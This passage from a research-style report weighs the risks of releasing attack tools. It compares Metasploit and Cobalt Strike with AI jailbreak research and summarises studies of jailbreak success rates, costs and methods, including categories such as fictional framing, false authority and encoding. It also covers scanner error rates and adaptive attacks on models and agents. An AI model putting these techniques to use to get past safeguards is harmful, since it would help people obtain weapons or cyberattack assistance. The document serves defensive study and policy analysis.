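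Metasploit gained acceptance over time. In an interview with Rapid7 (2019), Moore recalled that in 2003 many people did not consider it safe, or even legal, to use. Public agencies were using it for penetration tests and exercises by 2012, according to Route Fifty's *How zero-day exploits can improve security* (2012). SearchSecurity's *Metasploit Review* gives Moore's figure of about 65,000 installer downloads in a typical month, though it is impossible to tell from a download count who downloaded the tool or why.

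The common claim that Metasploit made penetration testing routine goes further and is much harder to show. Since the mid-2000s, the payment-card industry's security standard has required many companies that handle card data to commission a penetration test every year, which creates demand for testers whether or not a free tool exists. Metasploit probably made the rule cheaper to follow, which fits the previous section's suggestion that free tools matter most once somebody requires the testing.

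In *Empirical study of the impact of metasploit-related attacks*, Ramirez-Silva and Dacier (2007) searched for traces of Metasploit in four years of records from honeypots, which are decoy computers set up to attract attacks. They chose Metasploit because security experts regarded it as the typical tool of unskilled attackers. They found that a limited number of determined people tried new exploits almost immediately, and that the activity lasted no more than a day or two. They had expected the use of each new exploit to build up as word spread. If attackers of AI systems behave the same way, a defender who waits a month to run a new tool will miss the busiest period of attacks.

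Even a large overlap between Metasploit's exploits and real attacks would not prove that Metasploit caused the attacks, because contributors have good reason to write modules for flaws that are already under attack. VulnCheck, a company that tracks the exploitation of software flaws, found in a first count that 26% of Metasploit's modules matched a flaw that attackers were known to have used. Metasploit's module for EternalBlue, an exploit stolen from the US National Security Agency, came out after criminals had used the exploit to spread the WannaCry ransomware around the world in May 2017. Kerner reported in eWeek that the project defended the module by saying security staff needed the same tools that attackers were already using. That was plainly true in this case, although less capable attackers may still have welcomed a tidier version.

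### Attacks before and after disclosure

The best data on timing come from studies of how people disclose software flaws. In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) compared flaws whose finders told everyone at once (full disclosure) with flaws whose finders first told the software's vendor or a security company (limited disclosure). They used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems, which flag suspicious network traffic, at 960 firms.

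Full disclosure raised the risk of a first attack, and attacks spread faster and reached more of the firms. However, the total number of attacks was about the same in both groups, because attacks on fully disclosed flaws started and ended sooner. In a summary for LSE Business Review, the two researchers argue that these attacks ended sooner because defenders put countermeasures in place sooner, since attackers drop a method once it stops working. They inferred this from the attackers' behaviour, as the alerts do not record when each firm installed a patch.

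In the break-even model, m is close to 1 here, but the attacks come earlier. Firms that react quickly may benefit from full disclosure, while a firm that takes six months to install any patch gets attacked sooner and gains nothing. The researchers note that weaker and poorer groups may suffer more of the harm. They also found a larger effect when people were reporting many flaws at once, which suggests that attackers take advantage of busy defenders. Publishing an attack tool in such a period would probably do more harm than in a quiet one.

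The study has two limits. Alerts record attempts, most of which fail. The people who found the flaws also chose how to disclose them, so the two groups of flaws may have differed from the start, for example if people were quicker to publish flaws that already worried them.

Both groups in that study became public eventually, so it cannot show what happens when a flaw stays secret. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitraş, 2012) used records from 11 million computers to identify 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before anyone disclosed them. These secret attacks lasted 312 days on average, so secrecy did not protect everyone. But after disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000. The claim that attackers already know about a flaw can therefore be true of a few capable groups but false of nearly everyone else, which is the distinction Shevlane and Dafoe draw.

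### Which attackers use open tools

Litvak, who worked for the security firm Intezer, tried to find out who uses open attack tools. Information Security Buzz (2020) reported that he had collected data on 129 of them and searched malware samples and security reports for signs of their use. His map of the tools' users includes small malware gangs, sophisticated financial criminals and groups that work for governments.

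According to critics cited in Litvak (2020), in *VB2020*, government hackers use free software because open tools save attackers the work of developing their own. So a release can help even a group that could have done without it, because its programmers can spend their time on something else. An estimate of marginal risk based only on whether attackers could have built the tool will leave out this saving.

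Litvak also noticed that attackers rarely adopted tools that took a lot of understanding to use, even when the tools were obviously powerful. This is some evidence for the earlier argument that a packaged tool helps attackers more than a paper or rough code does.

Defenders can study open tools, an advantage that secret tools don't offer. In The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights*, Litvak said he had a way to write detection rules from the code of open tools, which is harder for attackers to disguise than the text inside a program. Intezer searched for users of one open-source library and found many samples of tools from Lazarus, a group linked to North Korea, that almost no security product had detected.

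*From Defense to Offense*, by Hilt and Zahravi of the security company Trend Micro, describes how criminals adapt what they find on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Some run a project unchanged. When security products already recognise it, others wrap it in a custom loader or use it as a template for their own tools. One example is APT41, a hacking group linked to China, which used an open red-team tool that sends its commands through Google Sheets and Google Drive, where they blend in with ordinary office traffic.

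Both projects show that open tools are regularly used in serious attacks, so defenders and amateurs are not their only users. Neither project can show how many of these attacks would have failed, or never started, if the tools had not been available.

### Cobalt Strike and restricted sale

Cobalt Strike, a commercial attack tool, is the best test of how well gated access works. Red teams use it to control the computers they have broken into, and ransomware gangs need to do the same. Happe and Cito say that sellers of such software often run background checks on buyers.

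Criminals obtained cracked copies of Cobalt Strike with the licence check removed. In 2020, the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future searched the Internet for servers that attackers use to control compromised machines. Of the servers it identified, 13.5% ran Cobalt Strike with its default settings. Some of these may have belonged to legitimate testers, and the figure excludes Cobalt Strike servers whose settings had been changed.

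In 2023 Microsoft, Cobalt Strike's owner Fortra and a health-sector security group won a US court order against the infrastructure behind cracked copies of the tool. Microsoft linked those copies to more than 68 ransomware attacks on healthcare organisations in more than 19 countries. In June 2024 police forces working with Europol flagged 690 internet addresses, and internet providers took 593 of them offline within a week. Fortra claimed in March 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies in circulation had fallen by 80% in two years.

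Fortra has an interest in that number, and fewer cracked copies do not necessarily mean fewer attacks. A gang that loses its copy of Cobalt Strike can switch to a similar free tool, such as Sliver, Mythic or Havoc. Open substitutes weaken the case for restricting any single tool.

Restricted sale still helped after the leak. Fortra owned the software and had never licensed it to criminals, so it could use copyright law against them. The developer of a tool released under the MIT licence would have to rely on computer crime laws instead.

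Happe and Cito treat control software like this as a special case. They think researchers can release AI attack agents openly because the agents are more like general-purpose testing programs. They would address the extra danger of autonomy in other ways, such as requiring a person to approve risky steps. Open release is already common in the field, as 10 of the 15 prototypes they reviewed came with their source code or other materials.

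### The Wassenaar controls

Governments have tried to restrict these tools through export controls. In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 countries that coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use goods, added software for creating, operating or communicating with "intrusion software" to their control list. They were mainly concerned about companies that sold surveillance systems to repressive governments.

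The definition was based on what the software did (evading security products, then extracting data or changing how a program runs), regardless of who used it or why, so it also covered software used by penetration testers. When the US Commerce Department published draft rules in May 2015, security companies and researchers objected that they might need a licence to report a flaw to a foreign vendor or discuss one with a colleague abroad. Delays while they waited for a licence would have helped attackers.

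The department dropped the draft, and the United States renegotiated with the other members. In December 2017 they agreed on exemptions for vulnerability disclosure and incident response. The US rule that took effect in 2022 has a broad exception for legitimate security work.

The Wassenaar controls never covered open release, because they exempt software in the public domain. A company might therefore have needed a licence to supply a program to foreign customers it had carefully vetted, but not to post the same program online for anyone to download. A government that copied this approach for AI testing tools would encourage the least controlled form of release.

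Happe and Cito cite an argument that restrictions on dual-use tools hinder their benefits more than their harms, because criminals can turn to black markets and law-abiding testers can't. The dispute over the Wassenaar draft supports this, because defenders expected to lose the most. The history of Cobalt Strike supports only part of the argument. Criminals did get copies, but there is little evidence that background checks kept many honest testers from buying it.

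### Where the comparison breaks down

The classification of software flaws in Howard's study helps show how far these lessons apply to AI. An implementation flaw is a mistake in carrying out a sound design, a design flaw is part of the design itself, and a configuration flaw comes from how somebody set up the system. Patches work best on implementation flaws. Most jailbreaks and prompt injections are closer to design flaws. A language model cannot reliably separate the instructions it should follow from the other text it reads, so these attacks usually get only partial fixes.

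| | Conventional software | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical fix | A patch that removes the flaw | Retraining or a filter, which reduces the success rate | Retraining, in a new version |
| Who has to act | Everyone who runs the software | The supplier, once | Everyone who runs the model |
| Can an attacker avoid the fix? | Yes, by finding a system nobody has patched | Only by finding a new variation | Yes, by keeping the old version |

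This matters most for Mitra and Ransbotham's result. Under full disclosure, attacks started sooner but also ended sooner, presumably because countermeasures had made them useless, so the total number of attacks did not change. If an AI developer can only halve an attack's success rate, attackers have less reason to give up. Attacks might then start sooner without ending sooner, and the total would rise.

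Hosted models do have an advantage over conventional systems, because the provider can fix a flaw centrally. Farmer's survey found well-known flaws across the Internet because each organisation had to fix its own systems and most had not done so. The comparison with conventional tools is therefore probably too pessimistic about a particular jailbreak prompt on a hosted model, but too optimistic about a method that generates new prompts and about any attack on an open-weight model, where the person running the model may be the attacker and have no wish to fix it.

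Defenders will also find it harder to detect attackers the way Litvak did. He could recognise open tools because attackers left the code on their victims' computers. An AI testing tool stays on the attacker's machine, and the target receives only text. The supplier of a hosted model can still search its traffic for published prompts, or for an account that sends thousands of odd requests, but searching for published prompts is much less useful against a tool that rewrites each one.

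Experience from the 1990s is a better guide to configuration flaws, which an AI supplier cannot fix for its customers. A retailer that gives its assistant access to every shopper's orders is in the same position as the banks in Farmer's survey, which could have found their mistakes with a free program.

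## Experiments on what public attack methods achieve against current models

Researchers can run published attacks on AI models and count how many work, while people studying conventional attack tools have to infer their effects from incident files and malware samples. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit founded in Berkeley, ran such tests on a large scale for its AI Security Leaderboard, launched on 29 July 2026. It collected mostly public jailbreak techniques, adapted them, and tried them on four companies' leading models.

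### How FAR.AI ran the test

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) divide jailbreaks into 67 building blocks. They took most of these from papers, code repositories, forums and chat servers, and developed a few themselves. Of the 67, 23 are core strategies, which carry the harmful request, often inside a fictional scene or an unfinished document. Another 21 add support, such as a false claim of authority. A further 17 change the form of the text, for instance by encoding it or turning it into an image, and six are fixed follow-up messages to send after the model's first reply.

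Each attack has one core strategy, any number of supporting blocks, at most one change of form and an optional follow-up. More than 100 million combinations are possible, and the researchers tested 1,500. Software picked 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer assembled the other 500, favouring blocks that tend to work in practice. The random set roughly represents an attacker who has the software but no sense of what works, and the expert set represents one who also has a sense of what works.

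The test set has 72 harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyber. Half are technical questions that outside specialists reviewed, and half are less technical but openly malicious. To save money, the researchers first tried each combination on eight requests per domain. If it succeeded on at least half, they tried it on 24 others, and if it again succeeded on at least half, they ran all 72. A combination that worked on at least 75% of the 72 counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain.

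### How many attacks worked

The table counts a combination once if it was universal in at least one domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | none found; estimated lower bound above $14,000 |
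| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | none found; estimated lower bound above $14,000 |

The expert set was half the size of the random set, so expertise made an even bigger difference than these counts show. On Grok 4.5, about one in 16 random combinations was a universal jailbreak, compared with roughly three in four of the expert's. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were one in 56 for the random combinations and nearly half for the expert's.

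But the expert did not uncover new kinds of weakness. Across the ten pairings of those two models with the five domains, the success rates of the two sets rose and fell together (a rank correlation of 0.93). So software that assembles public techniques blindly can lead an unskilled user to the same weak points, though with more failed attempts, which is a reason to worry about releasing it. But the experiment did not compare people with and without the software, so it cannot show how much the software itself adds.

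The attacks clearly made a difference. Every model refused almost all the chemical and explosives requests when the researchers sent them without a jailbreak.

Newer models were not always safer. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for biological requests on Grok 4.3 and none were on its successor, Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better in the other four domains. None of the 1,500 combinations worked on the newer Claude and GPT models or on their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The test conditions did not favour the newer Claude and GPT models. Timm and colleagues screened them at a medium reasoning level and the other two models at a high one, and more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak.

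The automated judge tended to undercount successes. When FAR.AI staff checked 600 responses, they found that it had counted 2.3% of failures as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. A jailbreak had to score 75% to count as universal, so one that really worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fall short. In biology the judge missed a third of successes, so even a jailbreak that always worked would score only 67% at that rate. The ten biological jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 show that a strong attack could still reach the threshold, probably because the judge misses fewer of the clearest successes. Even so, a count of zero for biology is weaker evidence of a model's resistance than it looks.

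Missed successes are less likely to explain the zeros for Claude and GPT, because the same check included 200 responses from the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and the reviewers found no real successes among them.

An attack succeeds in this test if the model gives a detailed and relevant answer, which doesn't show that the answer could cause real harm. Nobody checked whether the instructions were correct or would help someone build a weapon. Earlier research found that jailbreaking can make a model's answers worse, a loss known as the jailbreak tax. Timm and colleagues cite newer work in which this loss disappears as models become more capable, so developers can't rely on it.

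### What zero successes can prove

Suppose that a share p of all the possible combinations are universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5. The chance that 1,000 random picks all miss them is (1 − p)^1000. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003.

If all 1,000 attempts fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. The rule of three approximates this upper limit by dividing three by the number of attempts.

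The test shows that random search with these building blocks does not easily break the model. An attacker needs only one working attack, though, and many could still exist, since 0.3% of 100 million combinations is 300,000.

The rule assumes independent trials, which is reasonable for the random set because software drew it from the whole range of combinations. The rule does not suit the expert set. Five hundred failures there would give a limit of 0.6%, but one person chose those combinations, so they are poor evidence about the millions they left out.

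### What the dollar figures measure

The average cost per universal jailbreak is the amount the researchers spent attacking a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. They found 63 for Grok 4.5 at an average of $58 each, which implies they spent about $3,650, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro at $278 each, which implies about $5,000.

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a figure of $24 for cyber requests on Grok. It also claims that $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked in every domain. The $58 claim goes further than the technical report, where $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain. Random search found no universal jailbreaks for biology.

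An average can also mislead when many of the successes are alike. The press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) adds the two searches together and reports 448 "distinct" universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5. Many of these must be very similar, since the expert kept reusing a small set of effective blocks. Finding the first one is therefore harder than the total suggests.

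In Appendix B of the technical report, Timm and colleagues correct for this. They imagine an attacker who works through the combinations in random order, tries each on eight requests in a domain, and tests the survivors on about 100 more. The attacker stops at the first combination that proves reliable. The estimated cost is then

price per request × requests per combination × combinations tried × redundancy factor.

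The redundancy factor depends on how much the successful attacks overlap. For each pair, the researchers leave out any blocks that all the candidates share. They divide the number of blocks the two attacks have in common by the number of different blocks in the pair. Two attacks of four blocks each, with two blocks in common, contain six different blocks, so their overlap is 2/6, or one third. Each attack also gets a weight, which is its chance of passing both rounds of testing. The effective number of separate successes is

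(sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum, over all pairs, of weight × weight × overlap).

In an invented example, ten attacks each have a weight of 1, and any two overlap by one third. The top of the fraction is 10², or 100. On the bottom, each attack paired with itself counts 1, for a total of 10, and the other 90 pairings count one third each, adding 30. The result is 100/40, or 2.5. Ten similar successes are worth two and a half unrelated ones, so the estimated cost of finding the first success is four times as high as it would be if all ten were unrelated.

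With the correction, the estimates for the two weaker models look like this:

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 |
| Biological | above $14,200 | above $14,200 |

Grok 4.5 was cheapest to break in cyber, at an average cost of $24, but after the correction cyber is the most expensive of the four domains where attacks succeeded. This could happen if the cyber successes were near-copies of one another or only just passed the 75% threshold, since the formula discounts both. Grok 4.5 remains cheaper to break than Gemini 3.1 Pro under every setting the researchers tried, so the ranking of models is much more reliable than any single price.

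The $14,200 is also an estimate rather than a measured price. Where no attack worked, the researchers calculated the cost of a search by assuming about three successes, the most that the rule of three allows. They got the same figure for Claude Fable 5 in every domain and for Grok 4.5 in biology, so it can't be used to rank the safeguards that held. The figure is a lower bound on the average cost of a random search, so a lucky or well-informed attacker could pay less.

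All these prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, and they cover only the model supplier's charges, not the attacker's time or the risk that the supplier will close the account. That risk could matter a lot, because an attacker would send Grok 4.5 about 640 harmful requests before finding a jailbreak worth confirming. Screening each combination across the five domains takes 40 requests, and one in 16 combinations succeeds.

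### Published prompts and published mechanisms

Timm and colleagues' use of public sources is the most useful part of their report for decisions about publication. They rarely copied a prompt word for word, because they expected developers to have blocked any exact wording that had circulated widely. Instead they took the mechanism behind the prompt, the general trick that makes it work, and wrote a new version. They report no side-by-side test of the original prompts, so it is an assumption that those prompts had become less effective. The results for Grok and Gemini do support the claim that an attacker can adapt a public mechanism and make it work again.

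Old prompts also become less effective only if developers act on them. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) took a jailbreak for DeepSeek-V3.2 that had been posted on social media and tried it unchanged on that model's successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The new model refused all the harmful requests when asked directly, but the jailbreak succeeded on every one. The researchers estimated the attacker's effort at about 15 minutes.

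Withholding a working prompt therefore gives the developer time to block that wording before it reaches people who can copy a prompt but cannot write one. One company may take days to block it, and another may never do so.

Withholding the description of a mechanism that is already public achieves very little, because anyone can find it elsewhere. Deciding whether to publish a new mechanism is harder, because attackers could keep adapting it for months or years, but developers need to know about it to defend against the whole class of attack and not just one wording. FAR.AI's random search suggests that software that combines known mechanisms automatically can make up for a good deal of missing skill, so releasing such software may deserve more caution than publishing another paper about a familiar trick. FAR.AI kept the details of its working attacks out of the public report.

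But publishing a mechanism doesn't give attackers permanent access. The same 67 blocks that broke Grok and Gemini produced no universal jailbreak on the Claude and GPT models. Timm and colleagues attribute this to more than a year of work on layered safeguards, which Anthropic deployed in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. With layers, a request that gets past the model can still trigger a filter on its answer.

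FAR.AI turned this comparison into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets version 1.0 if none of the collected techniques, or their readily discoverable combinations, can reliably produce usable help with weapons of mass harm or cyberattacks. A model that fails can be broken with methods that competing developers have learned to stop. The report recommends defences that other companies already use: monitoring the model's reasoning and internal signals, filtering inputs and outputs separately, training the model to put the developer's instructions above the user's, and testing combinations of attacks as well as single ones. The standard leaves out many attacks, so passing it does not show that a model is secure.

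That is a fair minimum for a company that runs its model on its own servers. It is much harder to apply to open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can run it without the filters.

### When an open-weight model will answer anyway

A jailbreak adds little if the attacker can get the same help from another model. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports a test of six models by Scale AI, which sells red teaming. The test used 1,849 cyber misuse prompts written by people, and another language model judged whether each answer was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The worst performer, an open-weight model, gave such answers to 44% of the prompts. Every closed model from a leading developer stayed under 16%, and the best two stayed under 1%.

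The prompts already included 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate, so the 44% figure doesn't measure how often the open-weight model answers plain requests. Some open-weight models refuse plain requests almost every time. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro gave harmful help on 0.3% of direct requests. Adding the same short text to each request raised the rate to as much as 99.4%. That text matters most to people with no technical skill, because more skilled attackers who have a model's parameters can retrain it to stop refusing and may not need the text.

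FAR.AI's own method shows how much help is available without jailbreaking a closed model. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write the harmful requests for their test. They then had the model answer the requests, and built their scoring guide from the details in its answers. So for many of the requests, someone who jailbreaks Gemini may get little more than an open-weight model would have provided, unless Gemini's answer is more accurate. That would put m close to 1 in the break-even model.

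The most difficult tasks are an exception. In July 2026 The Decoder reported on tests by the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI. The leading US models achieved full exploits in 20 of 41 tasks, while the open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 achieved none. The UK institute still judged that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it initial access. So a jailbreak of a leading closed model is most useful to an attacker who needs an ability that open-weight models lack. An attacker targeting a small business with poor security may not need one. As open-weight models improve, they will be able to do more of these tasks, and a given jailbreak of a closed model will become less useful.

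### Attacks that adapt to their target

FAR.AI's test does not include GCG, the best-known public attack on language models. Zou and colleagues published GCG, the automated search behind the Broken Hill tool, in 2023. Their program repeatedly altered a string of text, guided by measurements from inside models it could inspect, until the string made those models comply. The same string could then work with other requests and on other companies' models.

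An attacker who gets past a hosted model's refusals may now also have to get past separate filters on the request, the reasoning and the answer. Some newer methods of searching for a weakness need only the target's replies.

Timm and colleagues excluded all methods of this kind because each needs its own resource-intensive search against the live target, which was impractical for a survey covering hundreds of requests and 1,500 combinations. But they say such a search is practical for a handful of prompts, which may be all a real attacker wants. They add that adaptive methods can be especially effective against the strongest models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The zeros for Claude and GPT therefore don't cover the attacks most likely to have worked against them.

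Other experiments suggest that the gap could be large. Lempinen and colleagues' scripted jailbreaks worked far more often once a small model adapted them. FAR.AI's *News* page describes a 2025 experiment with STACK, an attack that works through a system's safeguards one layer at a time. It succeeded in 71% of catastrophic-risk scenarios, while conventional attacks succeeded in none. The page also reports a September 2026 test of Qoder CLI, in which an adaptive attack succeeded on 27 of 30 malicious cyber requests. The leaderboard tested models only in plain chat.

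In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the UK AI Security Institute's work, Davies said that the institute's testers could still jailbreak every leading system they had tried, but that the time needed for some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. The increase helps against casual attackers, but it also makes published shortcuts more useful, since they could save an attacker hours of work instead of minutes.

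FAR.AI promised to add new models to the leaderboard as they came out. By mid-November 2026 its recent news posts included the Kimi test but no new edition, although the online table can change without an announcement. The July results may already be out of date for Grok, because newer versions may be harder to break. The security vendor F5 (2026) runs a separate index of common attacks. In August, Claude Fable 5 entered it at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom, which fits FAR.AI's findings. A later version of the index, F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, ranked Grok 4.7 High third, with 93.31 points to the leader's 98.00. F5 uses a different test, so this does not show that the newer Grok would meet the Minimal Standard.

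## Experiments on what open tools find for defenders

A defender needs more from a testing tool than an attacker, who needs only one attack that works. The defender needs a list of the system's weaknesses, and has to know which findings are real and what the tool did not try. Derczynski and colleagues had teams without specialist skills in mind as users of garak, and several experiments show how much such a team would learn from open tools.

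### Four scanners on the same four models

The first hands-on comparison came from Fujitsu. In *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024) ran four open tools against four models. The tools were garak, PyRIT, Giskard (a scanner that tailors its tests to a description of the application) and Meta's CyberSecEval (which concentrates on insecure and malicious code). The table gives the share of jailbreak attempts that each tool's own detector counted as successful.

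| Target model | garak | PyRIT | Giskard | CyberSecEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Command R | 73% | 8% | 57% | 51% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39% | 7% | 10% | 45% |
| Mistral Small | 59% | 30% | 18% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 55% | 9% | 8% | 49% |

The tools give different results for which model is weakest. Three of them rank Command R last, but PyRIT scores it almost level with the safest model and ranks Mistral Small last by a wide margin. For a company choosing between those two models, garak's results favor Mistral Small and PyRIT's favor Command R.

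Some disagreement between the tools is expected because each sends its own prompts, from 90 jailbreaks in Giskard to 802 in garak. But a team that runs only one tool won't see where the others disagree. The tools also had different gaps in coverage. Only PyRIT held multi-turn conversations with the target, but it had no tests for insecure code.

Brokman and colleagues then labelled more than a thousand replies by hand to check the detectors. In the worst case, garak's detectors had an error rate of 37% in identifying successful attacks. For example, one detector counted the word "unethical" as a refusal when the model was offering to produce unethical content, and another missed a success because the reply lacked a colon. Detectors built on language models did better overall, but one of them marked a proper refusal as a failure for not meeting a requirement the detector had made up.

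All four tools have changed since 2024, so the scores are now history. The trouble with detectors has lasted.

### When the detector is wrong

In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) collected about 23,000 replies from three models with a newer version of garak. They scored every reply twice, once with garak's default detectors, most of which follow fixed rules such as keyword matching, and once with a language model as judge. Any difference between the two sets of scores therefore had to come from the scoring method.

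In 22 of the 25 attack categories, the two methods disagreed on more than 5% of the replies. In six categories they disagreed on more than half, so the reported attack success rate depended mostly on the choice of detector.

To decide which method was right, the researchers used another language model as a referee. On the 22 disputed categories, the default detectors agreed with the referee 72% of the time, and the judge agreed with it 89% of the time. In a small check, the first author labelled 200 replies by hand and agreed with the referee on 93% of them. The judge and the referee may still make some of the same mistakes, because both are language models.

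The default rules still beat the judge in four of the 22 categories. Replacing every default detector with the judge added about $5 to a scan that cost just under $15. A better scan is therefore cheap, but a beginner who runs the default settings cannot tell which results to distrust.

Because most attacks fail, a detector that wrongly flags even a small share of failures can produce many false findings. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 attempts and 60 succeed. Its detector catches 90% of the successes, which is 54, and wrongly flags 5% of the 940 failures, which is 47. The tool then reports 101 successes, nearly half of them false, and an attack success rate of 10.1% instead of 6%.

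If p is the true success rate, c the share of successes the detector catches and e the share of failures it wrongly flags, then

reported rate = c × p + e × (1 − p),

and therefore

p = (reported rate − e) ÷ (c − e) = (0.101 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.06.

A team that knows its detector's error rates can recover the true rate this way, although the formula doesn't identify which of the 101 findings are real. To estimate the error rates, somebody has to label a sample of replies by hand. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026), a study of 596 human-labelled replies, recommends that every paper do this and also correct its success rates for precision, the share of flagged replies that are real successes. Precision here is 54 out of 101, or 53%. Correcting for it removes the 47 false alarms from the count but does not add the six successes the detector missed.

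The same detector also makes progress hard to see. The next table shows what it would report if the developer fixed some of the weaknesses and repeated the 1,000 attempts.

| Real successes | Caught | False alarms | Reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 54 | 47 | 101 |
| 30 | 27 | about 49 | about 76 |
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

Halving the real successes lowers the reported number by only a quarter. Removing them all still leaves 50 false alarms in the report, and a team that didn't know they were false might conclude that its repair had only half worked.

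Reading the 101 flagged replies is tedious but feasible. Finding the six missed successes among the other 899 replies is much harder, because a random sample of 100 would contain none of them about half the time.

If testers count a prompt as dangerous when any reply is flagged, requesting more replies makes a false alarm more likely. For example, if a tool requests ten replies to each prompt and its detector wrongly flags 5% of failed attempts independently, a prompt that never works has a 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, chance of being flagged at least once.

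Many real detectors probably have higher error rates than those in the example. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) compared public judges with human labels in a small study and found that one agreed 82% of the time and another 69%. Overall agreement can also overstate how well a judge detects real successes. FAR.AI's judge agreed with its reviewers on 89% of replies but missed nearly a quarter of the real successes.

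*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gave a harsher assessment of public judges, finding them only slightly better than chance on average when tested against 6,642 human labels. The sample contained only replies that another judge had flagged as harmful. It left out plain refusals, which are easy to score and make up most of an ordinary scan. The result therefore suggests that running a second judge over the flagged replies is a poor substitute for reading them, but it does not mean that a whole scan is worthless.

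Judges can also miss successes for superficial reasons. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, a refusal sentence at the start of a harmful reply changed the verdict of general-purpose language models used as judges in 39% to 88% of cases. Light rewording of this kind fooled a classifier trained for the task at most 6.7% of the time. A model that opens with a refusal and then answers could therefore look safe in one tool and unsafe in another.

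### Fixed test sets and adaptive testing

Even a perfect detector can score only the attacks that the tool sends. A fixed test set sends every target the same prompts, so a team can easily repeat the test and compare this month's version of its product with last month's. In adaptive testing, the tester changes the attack based on how the target responds. The results are harder to compare because they depend on the tester's skill, time and budget, but real attackers also adapt their attacks.

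Goodhart's law also applies to public test sets. Suppose a set contains 500 prompts built on 20 underlying tricks, and a developer trains its model until it refuses all 500. The attack success rate falls to zero whether the model has learned to resist the 20 tricks or only to recognise the 500 prompts. The developer could find out which by keeping some prompts that use each trick out of the training data and testing the model on them, before an attacker finds out by rewriting the prompts.

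In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences. The attack success rates originally reported for most of them were near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. On one benchmark, two defences against prompt injection had let through as little as 1% of the fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded against them over 95% of the time. Some of the defences involved training models on known attacks, and those failed too. The researchers checked the successes by hand, so detector errors do not explain the result.

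The researchers gave their attackers plenty of computing power and did not try to measure how much a break would cost. The experiment therefore shows that the defences can fail against a determined attacker, but not that an ordinary criminal could afford to defeat them. A good score on a fixed set of prompts still has some value, because it means that people who copy those prompts will mostly fail, but it is not an estimate of how the defences will perform when somebody tries something else.

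### AgentBreaker and the cost of adaptive testing

Adaptive testing has usually required skilled people or many calls to an expensive model. In August 2026, NVIDIA researchers Bar Lanyado and Eliya Cohen presented AgentBreaker, an open-source tool meant to make adaptive testing of agents cheaper. According to SC Media (2026), AgentBreaker tests an agent together with the software it can use. It identifies the agent's tools and what they can reach, looks for a weakness, tries to exploit it and adapts if the attempt fails. Several language models serve as attackers. The scanner tended to stall while adapting its attacks, so other models recommend what to try next.

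For the retailer's assistant, that means checking whether the order-lookup tool returns any customer's record on request, a flaw that a scan of the model alone would miss.

Lanyado and Cohen reported two measures. The exploit success rate is the share of an agent's vulnerable tools that the attacker exploited, and the attack success rate is the share of individual attempts that worked.

| Attacking model | Exploit success rate | Attack success rate |
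| --- | --- | --- |
| Open models without extra training (averages) | about 40–53% | 6.3–10% |
| Google's Gemini Pro | 60.4% | 14% |
| AgentBreaker with NVIDIA's small open model, after training | 66.1% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.2% | 16.1% |

The researchers found no suitable training data, so they used AI to invent 4,500 mock agents and kept the 1,000 most varied. Attacks on these produced about 5,000 training examples. A first round of training raised the small model's exploit success rate from 52.4% to 59.6%. The rest of the gain came after they filtered out failed attacks, refusals and other poor examples.

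Each run with the attacking model costs an estimated 75 to 125 times less than one with a leading commercial model. For a company with 150,000 agents, the number that the research firm Gartner predicts for large companies by 2028, that would cut the cost of testing from $100,000 to just over $1,000. The company could also run the attacking model on its own computers to keep the details of its agents private.

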